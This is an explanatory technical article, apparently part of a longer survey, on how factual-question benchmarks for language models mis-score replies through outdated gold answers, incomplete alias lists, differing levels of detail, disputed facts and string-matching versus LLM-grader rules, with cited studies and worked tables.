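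The problem looks much larger in *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tested 16 models, including recent large ones, on places affected by Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. On changes they had learned of, 12 of the 16 models still gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time when the question had no date. A tester who mentioned neither a date nor the reform would have classed most of these models as ignorant of it, while one who mentioned the reform would have classed them as up to date and overestimated how well they would answer someone typing in an old address. The old answers may have been so persistent because the old map had been in use for years, with a longer history than a typical football coach's tenure, and probably fills far more of the training text than the new one.

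A single model's answers can also date from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked two small open models about 18 recurring facts, each in three wordings. Some answers were correct for 2023, when the training data ended, and others had been correct in earlier years, so a single cutoff date, however carefully measured, will be wrong for many facts.

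### How many gold answers are out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much outdated gold answers affect the scores of eight models on five benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. One of the benchmarks, SelfAware, still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

The first step was to find the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. The language model Qwen2.5-14B classified each question three times, and the majority verdict was used. In a sample of 150 questions checked by hand, this method flagged every time-sensitive question, but about one in six flagged questions was not time-sensitive.

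They then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. A search tool looked for a relevant Wikipedia page, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from it. When Wikipedia did not cover the question, the system split it into smaller questions and searched the web up to 15 times, stopping when a language model rated the evidence sufficient. Three people reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate. Finally, an LLM grader compared the gold answer, the current answer and the model's reply with one another.

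The study defines three measures over the n time-sensitive questions in a benchmark:

**dataset drift score = (number where gold ≠ current) / n**

**evaluation misleading rate = (number where reply = current and reply ≠ gold) / n**

**temporal alignment gap = (number where reply = current) / n − (number where reply = gold) / n**

The drift score is the share of gold answers that are out of date. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong. The alignment gap is the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gave an outdated answer and was marked right. Replies that match both the current and outdated answers, or neither, do not affect the gap.

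The published drift scores range from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The misleading rate ranges from about 8% to 24%, the highest being GPT-4o-mini's on Natural Questions. The alignment gap is positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, so the old gold answers usually lowered a model's score more than they raised it.

### What this does to the whole score

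These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, which make up between 2% and 20% of each benchmark, so the effect on overall scores is much smaller. If 10% of a benchmark's questions are time-sensitive, a misleading rate of 15% lowers the model's overall score by 1.5 points. The table shows this conversion for GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks.

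| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Points lost for current answers | Points gained for outdated answers | Net loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

(The net figures come from unrounded values.) A peer reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper raised the same objection and calculated that outdated gold answers make up between 0.8% and 8.8% of each whole benchmark. The researchers replied that such figures understate the bias, which arises only within the time-sensitive questions. Their reply is fair for someone who studies those questions separately, but most people quote the overall score, and for them the reviewer's figures are the right ones.

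Outdated gold answers can distort a comparison between models more than they distort either model's score. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini beat Llama 3.1 8B by 73% to 70% when scored against the old gold answers, but by 78% to 58% against the current ones. The old answers inflated Llama's score by 12 points, which hid most of the gap between the two models.

BoolQ's drift score of 64% can't be right. GPT-4o-mini's replies matched the current answer on 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. That figure includes 17.1% where the reply didn't match the gold answer, which leaves 60.7% where it matched both. The gold answers to that 60.7% had not changed, so at most 39.3% of the gold answers can be out of date.

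A closer estimate is possible because the only answers are yes and no. When the right answer has changed, any definite reply must match either the gold answer or the current one. The misleading rate plus the undeserved credit should therefore equal the drift score, and for all eight models this sum is between 26% and 30%. On Natural Questions the sum can't exceed the drift score, but for GPT-4o-mini it is 35%, well above the published 24%. Each doubtful drift score matches, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against the current answers on the same benchmark, so a copying error in the table seems the most likely explanation.

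Even 26–30% may be too high for BoolQ, because the method counts any disagreement between the gold answer and the retrieved one as drift. If one retrieved answer in ten is wrong, about 10% of yes-or-no answers would seem to have changed even if none had. The original gold answer can also be wrong. One example Jiang and colleagues gave their reviewers is a question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. BoolQ's answer is yes, but the passage supplied with the question describes a paid version without adverts, which suggests there was a free version all along.

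Guessing also affects the BoolQ results. If 28% of the answers have changed, a model that guessed at random would match the current answer and miss the gold one on 14% of questions. The models' misleading rates on BoolQ range from 8% to 17%, so they are weak evidence that the models had learned the new facts. The results on the other benchmarks are more convincing, because a model is unlikely to guess a new name or number.

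The models in the study were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Seven were open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the eighth was GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024. A newer model that knew every current answer would lose a mark for every outdated gold answer. Based on the answers that were correct in July 2025, that would lower its score by about 0.8 points on TriviaQA, 3 on SelfAware, 4 on BoolQ and 7 on TruthfulQA, and more answers have changed since. Losses of that size can change the ranking of leading models whose scores are close. They are still much smaller than the gap of almost 60 points between exact match and human grading that Kamalloo and colleagues found for InstructGPT, although some of the answers that exact match wrongly rejected in that case were also time-dependent.

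### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to ask only about facts that do not change, such as where Dante was born. The gold answers then need no updating, and a cutoff matters only for recent events. But the test no longer covers office-holders, prices, laws or records, which users may well want current information about. This restriction would also remove 46% of the questions in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese fact-checking benchmark built from questions about misleading posts on social media, because their answers can change.

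A test maker can keep such questions by putting a date in them, as in "As of 1 January 2025, who was the chief executive of Apple?" This makes the gold answer permanent and helps the model recall the right period, but the score no longer describes what users get when they ask without a date. A date can also lower accuracy. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the current date given in the instructions that precede a conversation. Some dates reduced the accuracy of two Llama models by 10 points or more, and in those cases 11–52% of the replies contained a refusal or questioned the date. Models from the four other families tested had no significant losses. Some of the harmful dates were absurd, such as the year 3846. A plausible date in the question itself is probably much safer, but a tester should still compare refusal rates with and without it.

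Another approach is to store each answer with the dates when it started and stopped being valid. Zhao and colleagues take these dates from Wikipedia tables, so they can mark a reply against any year. This record can show that a wrong reply was right in 2019, for example, which is more informative than just marking it "incorrect". Building the record takes more work than listing one answer and can introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found that 15 were faulty.

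Scoring against a validity record can also overstate a model's accuracy if old answers get too much credit. One of Zhao and colleagues' measures multiplies the credit by 0.8 for each year an answer is out of date, so an answer three years out of date gets about half a mark. This is useful for studying how old a model's knowledge is, but as a measure of accuracy it rewards answers that are now false.

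Some benchmarks are refreshed instead. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) contrasts older benchmarks with fixed answers, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with FreshQA and RealTime QA, whose makers update the data or draw on recent information. According to the paper, the refreshed benchmarks separate current from outdated answers but don't model how fast each answer is likely to change. That rate is needed to decide how often to update an answer, since a share price changes daily and a head of state may stay in office for years.

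Software can refresh answers cheaply. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 looking up current answers to 798 time-sensitive questions from Natural Questions, about six cents each. At their measured accuracy, though, about 84 of the new answers would be wrong. Refreshing also makes the second mismatch worse, because every update moves the gold answers further past the cutoffs of older models. An unchanged model's score can then fall from one year to the next, and scores from different releases of the benchmark are not comparable.

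Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, fixed a reference date for each of the 1,913 claims in JSFactCheckBench. Unless the claim specifies another time, this is the day they collected the evidence. Annotators judged whether the claim was true on that date, and the model can be given the same date, which keeps the verdicts well defined. Using three professional annotators cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $14,000 in all. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels will go out of date and need periodic updates.

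Stating the reference date had mixed effects on the six models tested. It changed scores by up to 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change was statistically significant for three models in at least one setting. When the models had no evidence to read, the largest change was 0.026. A reference date makes the right answer clear to the tester, but a model may not use the date.

A reference date also has to suit every model in the comparison. Models often know less about the period leading up to their stated cutoff, so a date at least a year before the earliest cutoff is safer than one just before it. Testing how current a model's knowledge is requires separate questions with later dates.

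### One question from date to score

To score the Apple question fairly, a test maker could store two answers with the dates when each is correct: Tim Cook from 2011 to 31 August 2026, and John Ternus from 1 September 2026. Suppose three hypothetical models take the test in December 2026. Model A's training data ended in mid-2025. Models B and C learned about the handover, but B still answers "Tim Cook" unless the question includes a date.

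| Question | Gold answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date, gold answer never updated | Tim Cook | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| No date, gold answer refreshed | John Ternus | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| As of 1 January 2025 | Tim Cook | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| As of 1 October 2026 | John Ternus | rejected | accepted | accepted |

If the question has no date and the gold answer is outdated, only C is marked wrong, even though its reply is correct. Updating the gold answer fixes this, but A and B then both appear to lack the new fact. The question dated January 2025 is fair to all three models. The question dated October 2026 distinguishes A, which lacks the new fact, from B, which has it but needs a prompt to produce it.

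The test maker should then leave questions dated after a model's cutoff out of that model's main score. Suppose a test has 100 dated questions, and 20 of them fall after model A's cutoff. Model A answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, and it also gets 4 of the 20 right because those answers haven't changed. Its main score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A single score over all 100 questions would be 64%, and 16 of the 36 lost marks would be for facts that model A could not have learned.

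## Listing every answer that should count as correct

Even a gold answer for the right date may be only one of several correct replies. For example, "Tim Cook" and "Timothy Donald Cook" name the same person. Leaving a correct name off the accepted-answer list lowers S in the scoring identity, and including a wrong name raises F.

### Building the list

Writing accepted-answer lists by hand is slow, so test makers usually take the names from a public database. To do this, they need the gold answer's entry. Benchmarks built from Wikidata, such as PopQA, already have it. For other benchmarks, software looks up the name, which several entries may share. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found more than one possible Wikidata entry in about 30% of cases. They picked the entry with the lowest identification number and later removed questions that did not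 fit the entry's description. The oldest entries have the lowest numbers and tend to be about well-known things, so this shortcut probably fails most often for obscure answers.

The software then collects the entity's other names. For Sun Life Stadium in Florida, Si and colleagues got five more from Freebase, a now-closed Google database, including "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Pro Player Park". Lists like this go out of date just as gold answers do, and this one lacks "Hard Rock Stadium", the stadium's name since 2016.

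Test makers now mostly use Wikidata, where each entry has a main label and sometimes aliases. The *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* (2021) found that the median entry has about four labels and aliases in total across all languages. Delpeuch explains in *OpenTapioca* (2019) that editors add aliases mainly to make entries easier to find and do not aim for a complete set. At the time, "Trump" was an alias for Donald Trump, but "Cameron" was not one for David Cameron.

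Another source is Wikipedia redirects, which forward readers from one title to another, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Some redirects are not alternative names. For example, a book's title may redirect to the article about its author. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only 33 categories of redirect to collect other names for the entities in its questions. Some of these categories cover common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo. A knowledge test can reasonably accept these because it is still clear which player the answer refers to.

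The third step is to remove ambiguous names. Wikidata lists "us" as an alias for the United States, so under containment matching a reply could pass just by using the word "us". *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* used GPT-4.1 to filter out such aliases, while Nishida and colleagues dropped any redirect that was also another entity's main label. *ParaNames 1.0* (2024), a collection of names in more than 400 languages, leaves out all Wikidata aliases because many correspond only loosely to the entity, as "Notorious RBG" does to the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

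Rejecting "Notorious RBG" is too strict for a factual test, because the nickname clearly identifies Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Whether a name is ambiguous also depends on the question. "Cook" is enough for a question about who has run Apple, because only one of the thousands of people with that name has done so. "Williams" is not enough for a question about who won the 2002 Wimbledon women's final, because Serena Williams beat her sister Venus.

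Finally, someone should read a sample of the replies that the scorer accepts only because of the added names.

### How much longer lists raise scores

Si and colleagues followed most of these steps for three benchmarks. Their system retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and BERT, a Google language model, selected a span of text from the top ten as the answer. They scored the replies by exact match, first against the original gold answers and then against the longer lists. For TriviaQA, they used aliases that the benchmark's makers had already collected from Wikipedia. For each benchmark, they also read 50 replies that only the longer lists accepted.

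| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers per question, before | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepted answers per question, after | 13.04 | 14.03 | 5.60 |
| Gold answers with aliases in the database | 72% | 88% | 32% |
| Exact match, before | 34.9% | 49.9% | 18.9% |
| Exact match, after | 36.4% | 54.7% | 19.6% |
| Share of rejected replies that the longer list accepted | 2.3% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
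| Newly accepted replies that were correct | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

Almost all of the gain came from correct replies. Of the 150 replies, the researchers judged two wrong and two debatable, and one answered an invalid question. In one debatable case, the system was asked who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the system replied "Rufus", the band Khan sang in.

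On Natural Questions, adding eleven answers per question made only about 2% of the rejected replies count as correct. Si and colleagues mention a 2020 competition in which human judges rated nearly a third of the replies that matched no listed answer as definitely or possibly correct. The competition tested different systems, but the contrast suggests that missing aliases cause only a small share of wrong rejections.

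The gain also depends on which database supplies the aliases. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Freebase aliases raised the score from 49.3% to 51.8%, while Wikipedia aliases raised it to 54.1%, mainly because more of the answers matched a Wikipedia title.

These results come from a system that copied its answers from passages, so the gains may differ for models that write freely. A chat model can use any name it has learned, which may make aliases more useful, at least when it replies with only a name.

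Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, had Llama 2 7B rank the right answer against up to 50 wrong ones in nine languages, with no passages to copy from. Counting every Wikidata alias as right raised all the scores, and the same type of prompt still worked best. Some of that rise is automatic, because a model that ranked names at random would put a right one first about 2% of the time if one of 51 names were right, but about 9% of the time if five of 55 were.

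### Aliases that let wrong answers through

Si and colleagues found many more bad aliases when they used the lists for training. They trained the system on any retrieved passage that contained the gold answer or one of its aliases, and they read 50 of the passages added by the aliases for each benchmark. The alias was a correct answer in 48 of them for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and only 31 for SQuAD. Scored against the original gold answers, the retrained system improved from 34.9% to 35.8% on Natural Questions but fell from 18.9% to 18.3% on SQuAD.

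The SQuAD errors show how an alias can go wrong. In a question about which city in France a torch relay started in, the gold answer is Paris, but the database also gave "France". Another question is about the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, "the people's club". The nickname and the official name are aliases of one entity in the database, so the list of correct answers also included "Everton F. C.". In a third case, "III" was a fair alias for the answer 3, but the software found it in "APG III", the name of a system for classifying plants.

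In ten of the 16 wrong SQuAD examples, as in the Everton one, the question asks for a particular name. Si and colleagues suspect that such questions are common in SQuAD because its question writers worked from Wikipedia paragraphs, and an article's first paragraph often lists the subject's other names. With automatic aliases, a model can be marked correct for repeating part of the question. For example, "Stevie Wonder" would count as a correct answer to "What is Stevie Wonder's birth name?"

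A simple precaution is to remove any alias that appears in the question. This would remove "France" and "Stevie Wonder", and also "Everton F. C." if the software matches it to "Everton football club". The gold answer has to stay even if it appears in the question, because some questions list the possible answers. For questions about nicknames, former names or abbreviations, the safest list contains only the gold answer and its spelling variants.

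A bad alias affects a score only if a model gives it as an answer. This probably explains why the newly accepted test replies were so much cleaner than the training passages. Another model might output "France" more often, so a test maker should repeat the hand check for each new kind of model.

### Alias lists for obscure answers

Obscure answers could easily have shorter lists of accepted names, because fewer editors work on their database entries. If so, models would be marked wrong more often on these answers for giving a valid name. No published study appears to count English aliases by how popular the answer is, so the size of this effect is unknown.

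The available evidence is indirect. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that 42.3% of the people in Wikidata have an English alias, 18.4% a German one and 8.2% a Mandarin one, but it does not split these figures by popularity. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) sorts entities by page views and shows that names in languages other than English are scarcer for entities with fewer views. Fewer than 15% of the least popular entities had a name in Japanese or Chinese.

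Some obscure answers have no Wikidata entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a database of entities that a language model generated. Of 1,000 entities sampled from it, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, and most of those were also rare in the generated database. Some of the missing entities may be the model's mistakes, but the figure suggests that looking up an obscure answer will often fail.

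A short list of accepted answers can be complete, since a small village may have only one name. It is more likely to miss a correct answer when the answer is a person whose name English writers spell in several ways. One of Yona and colleagues' questions asks who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English. The gold answer is "Michael Madhusudan Dutta", but many English sources spell the surname "Dutt".

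Whether aliases matter depends on how popular the answer is, and an obscure subject can have a famous answer. One of Nishida and colleagues' questions is which sport José García Castro plays. Few people know the player, but the answer is soccer, which any good database also lists as football. Yona and colleagues ask for the name of the little-known August von Hayek's child, and the answer is the economist Friedrich Hayek. Many answers to Mallen and colleagues' questions were also common, such as a country, a sport or an occupation, so missing aliases are unlikely to explain much of the drop in accuracy they found for obscure subjects.

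Listing too few accepted forms of obscure answers may not widen the gap between a model's scores on famous and obscure answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions with famous answers and 20% of those with obscure ones, and the scorer accepts 95% and 85% of these correct replies. Ignoring any wrong replies the scorer accepts, the model scores 57% and 17%, so the gap is still 40 points. The scorer rejects three times as large a share of the correct replies with obscure answers, but the model gives fewer of them. A test maker could measure the real acceptance rates by grouping questions by the answer's page views and checking a sample of replies from each group by hand.

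### Answers at another level of detail

An alias list does not cover replies that are correct but less specific than the gold answer. If the gold answer is a full date of birth, a reply that gives only the correct year gets no credit. Yona and colleagues cite estimates that differences in detail cause about 10–15% of the disagreements between string matching and human judges.

One example is Mark Bils, a professor born on 1 December 1958. When asked several times for his date of birth, ChatGPT gave answers that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Each full date was wrong, but the year was right, which suggests the model had learned it.

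To measure how much knowledge such errors hide, the researchers added less specific answers to 12,452 questions. Another language model, Google's PaLM 2-L, wrote them using short descriptions from Wikidata. For example, the accepted answers for Fiona Lewis's birthplace are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A manual check of 358 answers found no factual errors, but about 6% of the cases were uninformative, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

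A reply counts as accurate if it matches any answer on the list. A second score rewards detail:

**informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))**

Here i is the position of the matching answer, counting from the most specific, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" gets 1, "Essex" about 0.61 and "England" about 0.37.

Accepting less specific answers made little difference by itself. PaLM 2-L matched the original gold answer on 49.5% of questions and a less specific accepted answer on another 5.6%. The model usually gave a specific answer even when it was wrong. *Granuscore* (2026) similarly reports that models often answer at the level of detail the question implies instead of adjusting it to their confidence.

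The researchers then sampled several replies to each question and had a language model state what they had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With this method, accepting less specific answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Some of the vague replies replaced specific ones that would have been right, so the method did not uncover 20 points of hidden knowledge. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, the published figures imply that the share of questions answered correctly at any level of detail rose from about 50% to 57%, while the share with a fully specific correct answer fell from about 45% to 37%.

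The combined replies also changed the results for obscure entities. Accuracy against the original gold answers fell steeply as entities became less popular, but it levelled off when correct answers at any level of detail counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know something about even very rare entities. They acknowledge that guessing from names could explain part of this, because a country of birth is much easier to guess than a city.

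Test makers differ in how they handle replies that are more or less specific than the gold answer. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) gives its LLM grader the accepted-answer lists from three benchmarks and instructs it not to credit broader or narrower answers. Read literally, this would reject "Westcliff-on-Sea" if the gold answer were "Essex", although the reply is true and more precise. The grader instructions in *ListQA* (2026) allow for gold answers with more detail than the question requires, giving the example of "San Francisco, California" for a question that asks only for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters.

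The cleanest solution is to specify in the question how detailed the answer should be, as in "In what year was Mark Bils born?" For numerical answers, a test maker can state an acceptable range, as Haas and colleagues do in SimpleQA Verified.

### Facts on which sources differ

Sometimes a question has two different answers, each supported by a reliable source. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tests how models handle such cases with ElephantBench, a benchmark published in August 2026. The researchers looked for pairs of web pages that disagreed about the same fact, searching among pages that a quality filter had rejected. They wrote 8,254 candidate questions and kept 1,094 after a language model checked the source pages, a web agent found independent support for each account, and human reviewers read the evidence. These cover only about 400 separate disagreements, because many appear in more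 than one question.

The models were prompted to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed. An LLM grader marked each reply as complete if it gave all the verified accounts, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong answer. The grader's labels matched those of human annotators on 90–93% of the replies the annotators checked. The table shows five of the 32 models.

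| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

The strongest models nearly always gave at least one verified account. The source pages were obscure, but many of the subjects, including Mother Teresa and Marilyn Monroe, are famous, so this result does not mean the models get 97% of obscure facts right.

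A partial reply is also weak evidence that the model lacks the other account. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete replies by 14 percentage points, so the model had stored many accounts that it otherwise left out. But Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, gave both reported dates for Monroe's death without reasoning and only one with it. Still, web coverage of the less common account mattered. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of pages supporting it (on a logarithmic scale) went with a 15-point higher share of complete replies.

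A benchmark with one gold answer per question would wrongly reject many of the partial replies. If the gold answer were chosen at random from the two accounts, GPT-5.5 would lose about 24 points for answers that have a reliable source. The real loss would probably be smaller, because both the benchmark and the model would tend to give the more common account. Ordinary benchmarks also contain far fewer disputed facts than one built entirely from them.

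Adding every published account to the list of accepted answers would be too lenient. ElephantBench accepts both 26 and 27 August 1910 as reported birth dates for Mother Teresa, but the models that gave both dates typically gave the 26th as her birth and the 27th as her baptism. The benchmark also lists two counts of the votes in favour of a New Zealand marriage bill at its first reading, 78 and 80, which differ because the tally was corrected. In both cases, an ordinary test should accept only the correct answer.

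In other cases, sources really do disagree. Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic include 50 million and more than 100 million, and a fair test would accept either. If two answers differ because they refer to different things, such as a global and a European release date, the test maker should reword the question to specify one. If nobody can establish which answer is right, the test maker can list both or drop the question.

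## Matching the reply to the accepted answers

After dating a question and listing its accepted answers, the test maker needs a rule for deciding which replies match the list. The rule determines S and F in the scoring identity, where S is the share of correct replies that are marked correct and F is the share of wrong replies that are. Strict rules keep F close to zero but can make S very low, while lenient rules tend to raise both.

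### Rules that compare strings

The text clean-up before exact-match scoring has not changed since SQuAD, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) still uses it. This clean-up makes "The Beatles." match "Beatles", but some trivial differences remain. Kamalloo and colleagues report that "s-block" does not match "s block". The clean-up deletes the hyphen, leaving "sblock".

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

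**F1 = 2pr / (p + r)**

Here p is the share of the reply's words that appear in the gold answer, and r is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the reply. The reply "Tim Cook" shares one word with "Timothy Donald Cook", so p is 1/2, r is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. If there are several accepted answers, the reply's F1 is the highest it gets against any of them.

Some versions of containment matching look for the accepted answer as a run of characters, so a reply of "Tirana" counts as containing "Iran". *Not One Belief* (2026) avoids this by matching whole words, but it also accepts a reply that appears inside an accepted answer. "Donald" would therefore match "Timothy Donald Cook" and count as a correct name for Apple's chief executive.

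The table applies these rules to the question "As of 1 January 2025, who was the chief executive of Apple?" The gold answer is "Timothy Donald Cook" and the only alias is "Tim Cook".

| Reply | Exact match | F1, gold answer only | F1, with alias | Alias matching | Containment | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Donald Cook | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Tim Cook | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
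| Apple's chief executive was Tim Cook. | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tim Cook, who co-founded Apple in 1976 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | Yes, with a false detail |
| Donald Trump | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Steve Jobs, not Tim Cook | 0 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0 | 1 | No |

When only the gold answer counts, "Donald Trump" and "Tim Cook" get the same F1 score. Adding "Tim Cook" as an alias fixes this, but "Steve Jobs, not Tim Cook" then scores higher than the correct full sentence, so no F1 threshold could separate the right replies from the wrong ones here.

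### Rules that compare meanings

BEM (BERT Matching) is a small language model trained on pairs of SQuAD answers that people had labelled as equivalent or not. Given the question, a gold answer and the reply, it predicts whether the two answers mean the same thing.

An LLM grader needs no special training. Kamalloo and colleagues showed InstructGPT the question, the gold answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. A grader can also use what it has learned about the subject. When asked what Beijing used to be called, one system replied "Jicheng". The gold answer was "Peking", but Jicheng is also a valid former name, and a grader may have learned that name even if nobody listed it as an accepted answer.

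A good grader would agree with the last column of the table. The hardest case is the reply that names Cook but wrongly calls him a founder of Apple, because the verdict depends on whether the grader marks the answer or the whole reply. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) penalise a false statement only if it concerns what the question asks about. That is a sensible standard for a knowledge test, and the grader's instructions should state it.

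### Twelve systems marked by hand

Kamalloo and colleagues found InstructGPT's large gap between exact match and human marking in a 2023 comparison of 12 systems. They drew their 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the Natural Questions test set. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia before answering, and the other two were InstructGPT with and without the 64 examples in its prompt.

Two of the researchers marked the 1,490 different replies, using a search engine where necessary. They did not know which system had written a reply or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 replies, mostly to questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person settled the disagreements.

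| System | Exact match | F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | GPT-4 as grader | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 27.5% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| DPR (copies text from a passage) | 45.9% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² (writes an answer from passages) | 53.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

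Human marking raised all 12 scores, by an average of 24 points. DPR gained the least (13 points) and InstructGPT without examples gained the most (59). Because exact match penalised some systems much more than others, it also ranked them badly. EMDR² came first under exact match, but human marking put InstructGPT with examples first.

The researchers compared each scoring method's full ranking of the systems with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Tau was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for F1, 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT as the grader and 0.79 for GPT-4. If ties are ignored, exact match agreed with the human ranking on about three in five pairs, and InstructGPT agreed on about seven in eight.

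The human markers accepted 493 replies that matched no gold answer. The researchers sorted these replies by the cause of the mismatch.

| Main causes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| The question has many valid answers | 20.6% | the US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
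| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where "Mestizos" is correct |

Only 9.3% of the 493 replies used another name for the same entity, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". This is consistent with the small gain Si and colleagues got by adding aliases to Natural Questions. Another 10.1% contained the gold answer word for word inside a longer explanation.

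That second figure probably understates the effect of long replies. The researchers classified a long reply only by the part that held the answer, so a full sentence containing an unlisted name would count as a naming problem. Most of the 12 systems also gave short answers, unlike chat models.

Automatic graders accepted most of the 493 replies, but BEM rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. The graders were not much better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong. GPT-4 also rejected two replies identical to a gold answer, including "Jermaine Jackson" for a question about who sings "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson.

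An older remedy is to write each gold answer as a regular expression, a pattern that allows for optional or alternative words. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on 444 questions from a 2002 competition whose gold answers were already written this way. The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human marking did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Their scores were still 9.9 points too low on average, and only human marking put InstructGPT ahead of the best system from 2002.

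### Other names or extra words

If a lenient rule raises a model's score, the model may have used other names for the right answers or put extra words around them. To help separate these causes, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) scored the same replies under three rules in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*. They wrote 8,920 questions about court cases and laws, such as who wrote the majority opinion in *Lau v. Nichols*, and gave them to eight open models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

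Exact match here accepted only an entity's main name in Wikidata, while alias and containment matching also accepted its aliases. The models could answer "I don't know", and the table shows precision, the percentage of attempted questions that each rule marked correct.

| Model and prompt | Exact match | Alias matching | Containment | Gain from aliases | Further gain from containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
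| SaulLM, five examples | 35.6 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3, five examples | 32.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 26.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 7B, five examples | 25.0 | 45.3 | 65.8 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| Mistral, five examples | 8.1 | 11.1 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 51.9 |
| SaulLM, no examples | 3.7 | 4.4 | 68.3 | 0.7 | 63.9 |

With five examples in the prompt, aliases account for 82% of SaulLM's total gain but only 5% of Mistral's. Mistral usually surrounded its answer with other words, so a longer alias list hardly helped. Mistral ranked last of the eight models under exact match and third under containment.

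SaulLM is a version of Mistral with further training on legal texts. Without examples, SaulLM was wordy too, and nearly all of its gain came from containment, so training alone does not explain the difference in format. It also needed the examples to learn how to reply. El Hamdani and colleagues also tried giving a single example, but this was not enough to teach most models the format.

SaulLM's 81.2% is also flattering because the model, when given examples, answered only 60% of the questions. It got 48.9% of all the questions right under containment, compared with 59.4% for Mistral. When the prompt did not offer "I don't know" as an option, the two models' precision was almost the same, 62.9% and 60.0%.

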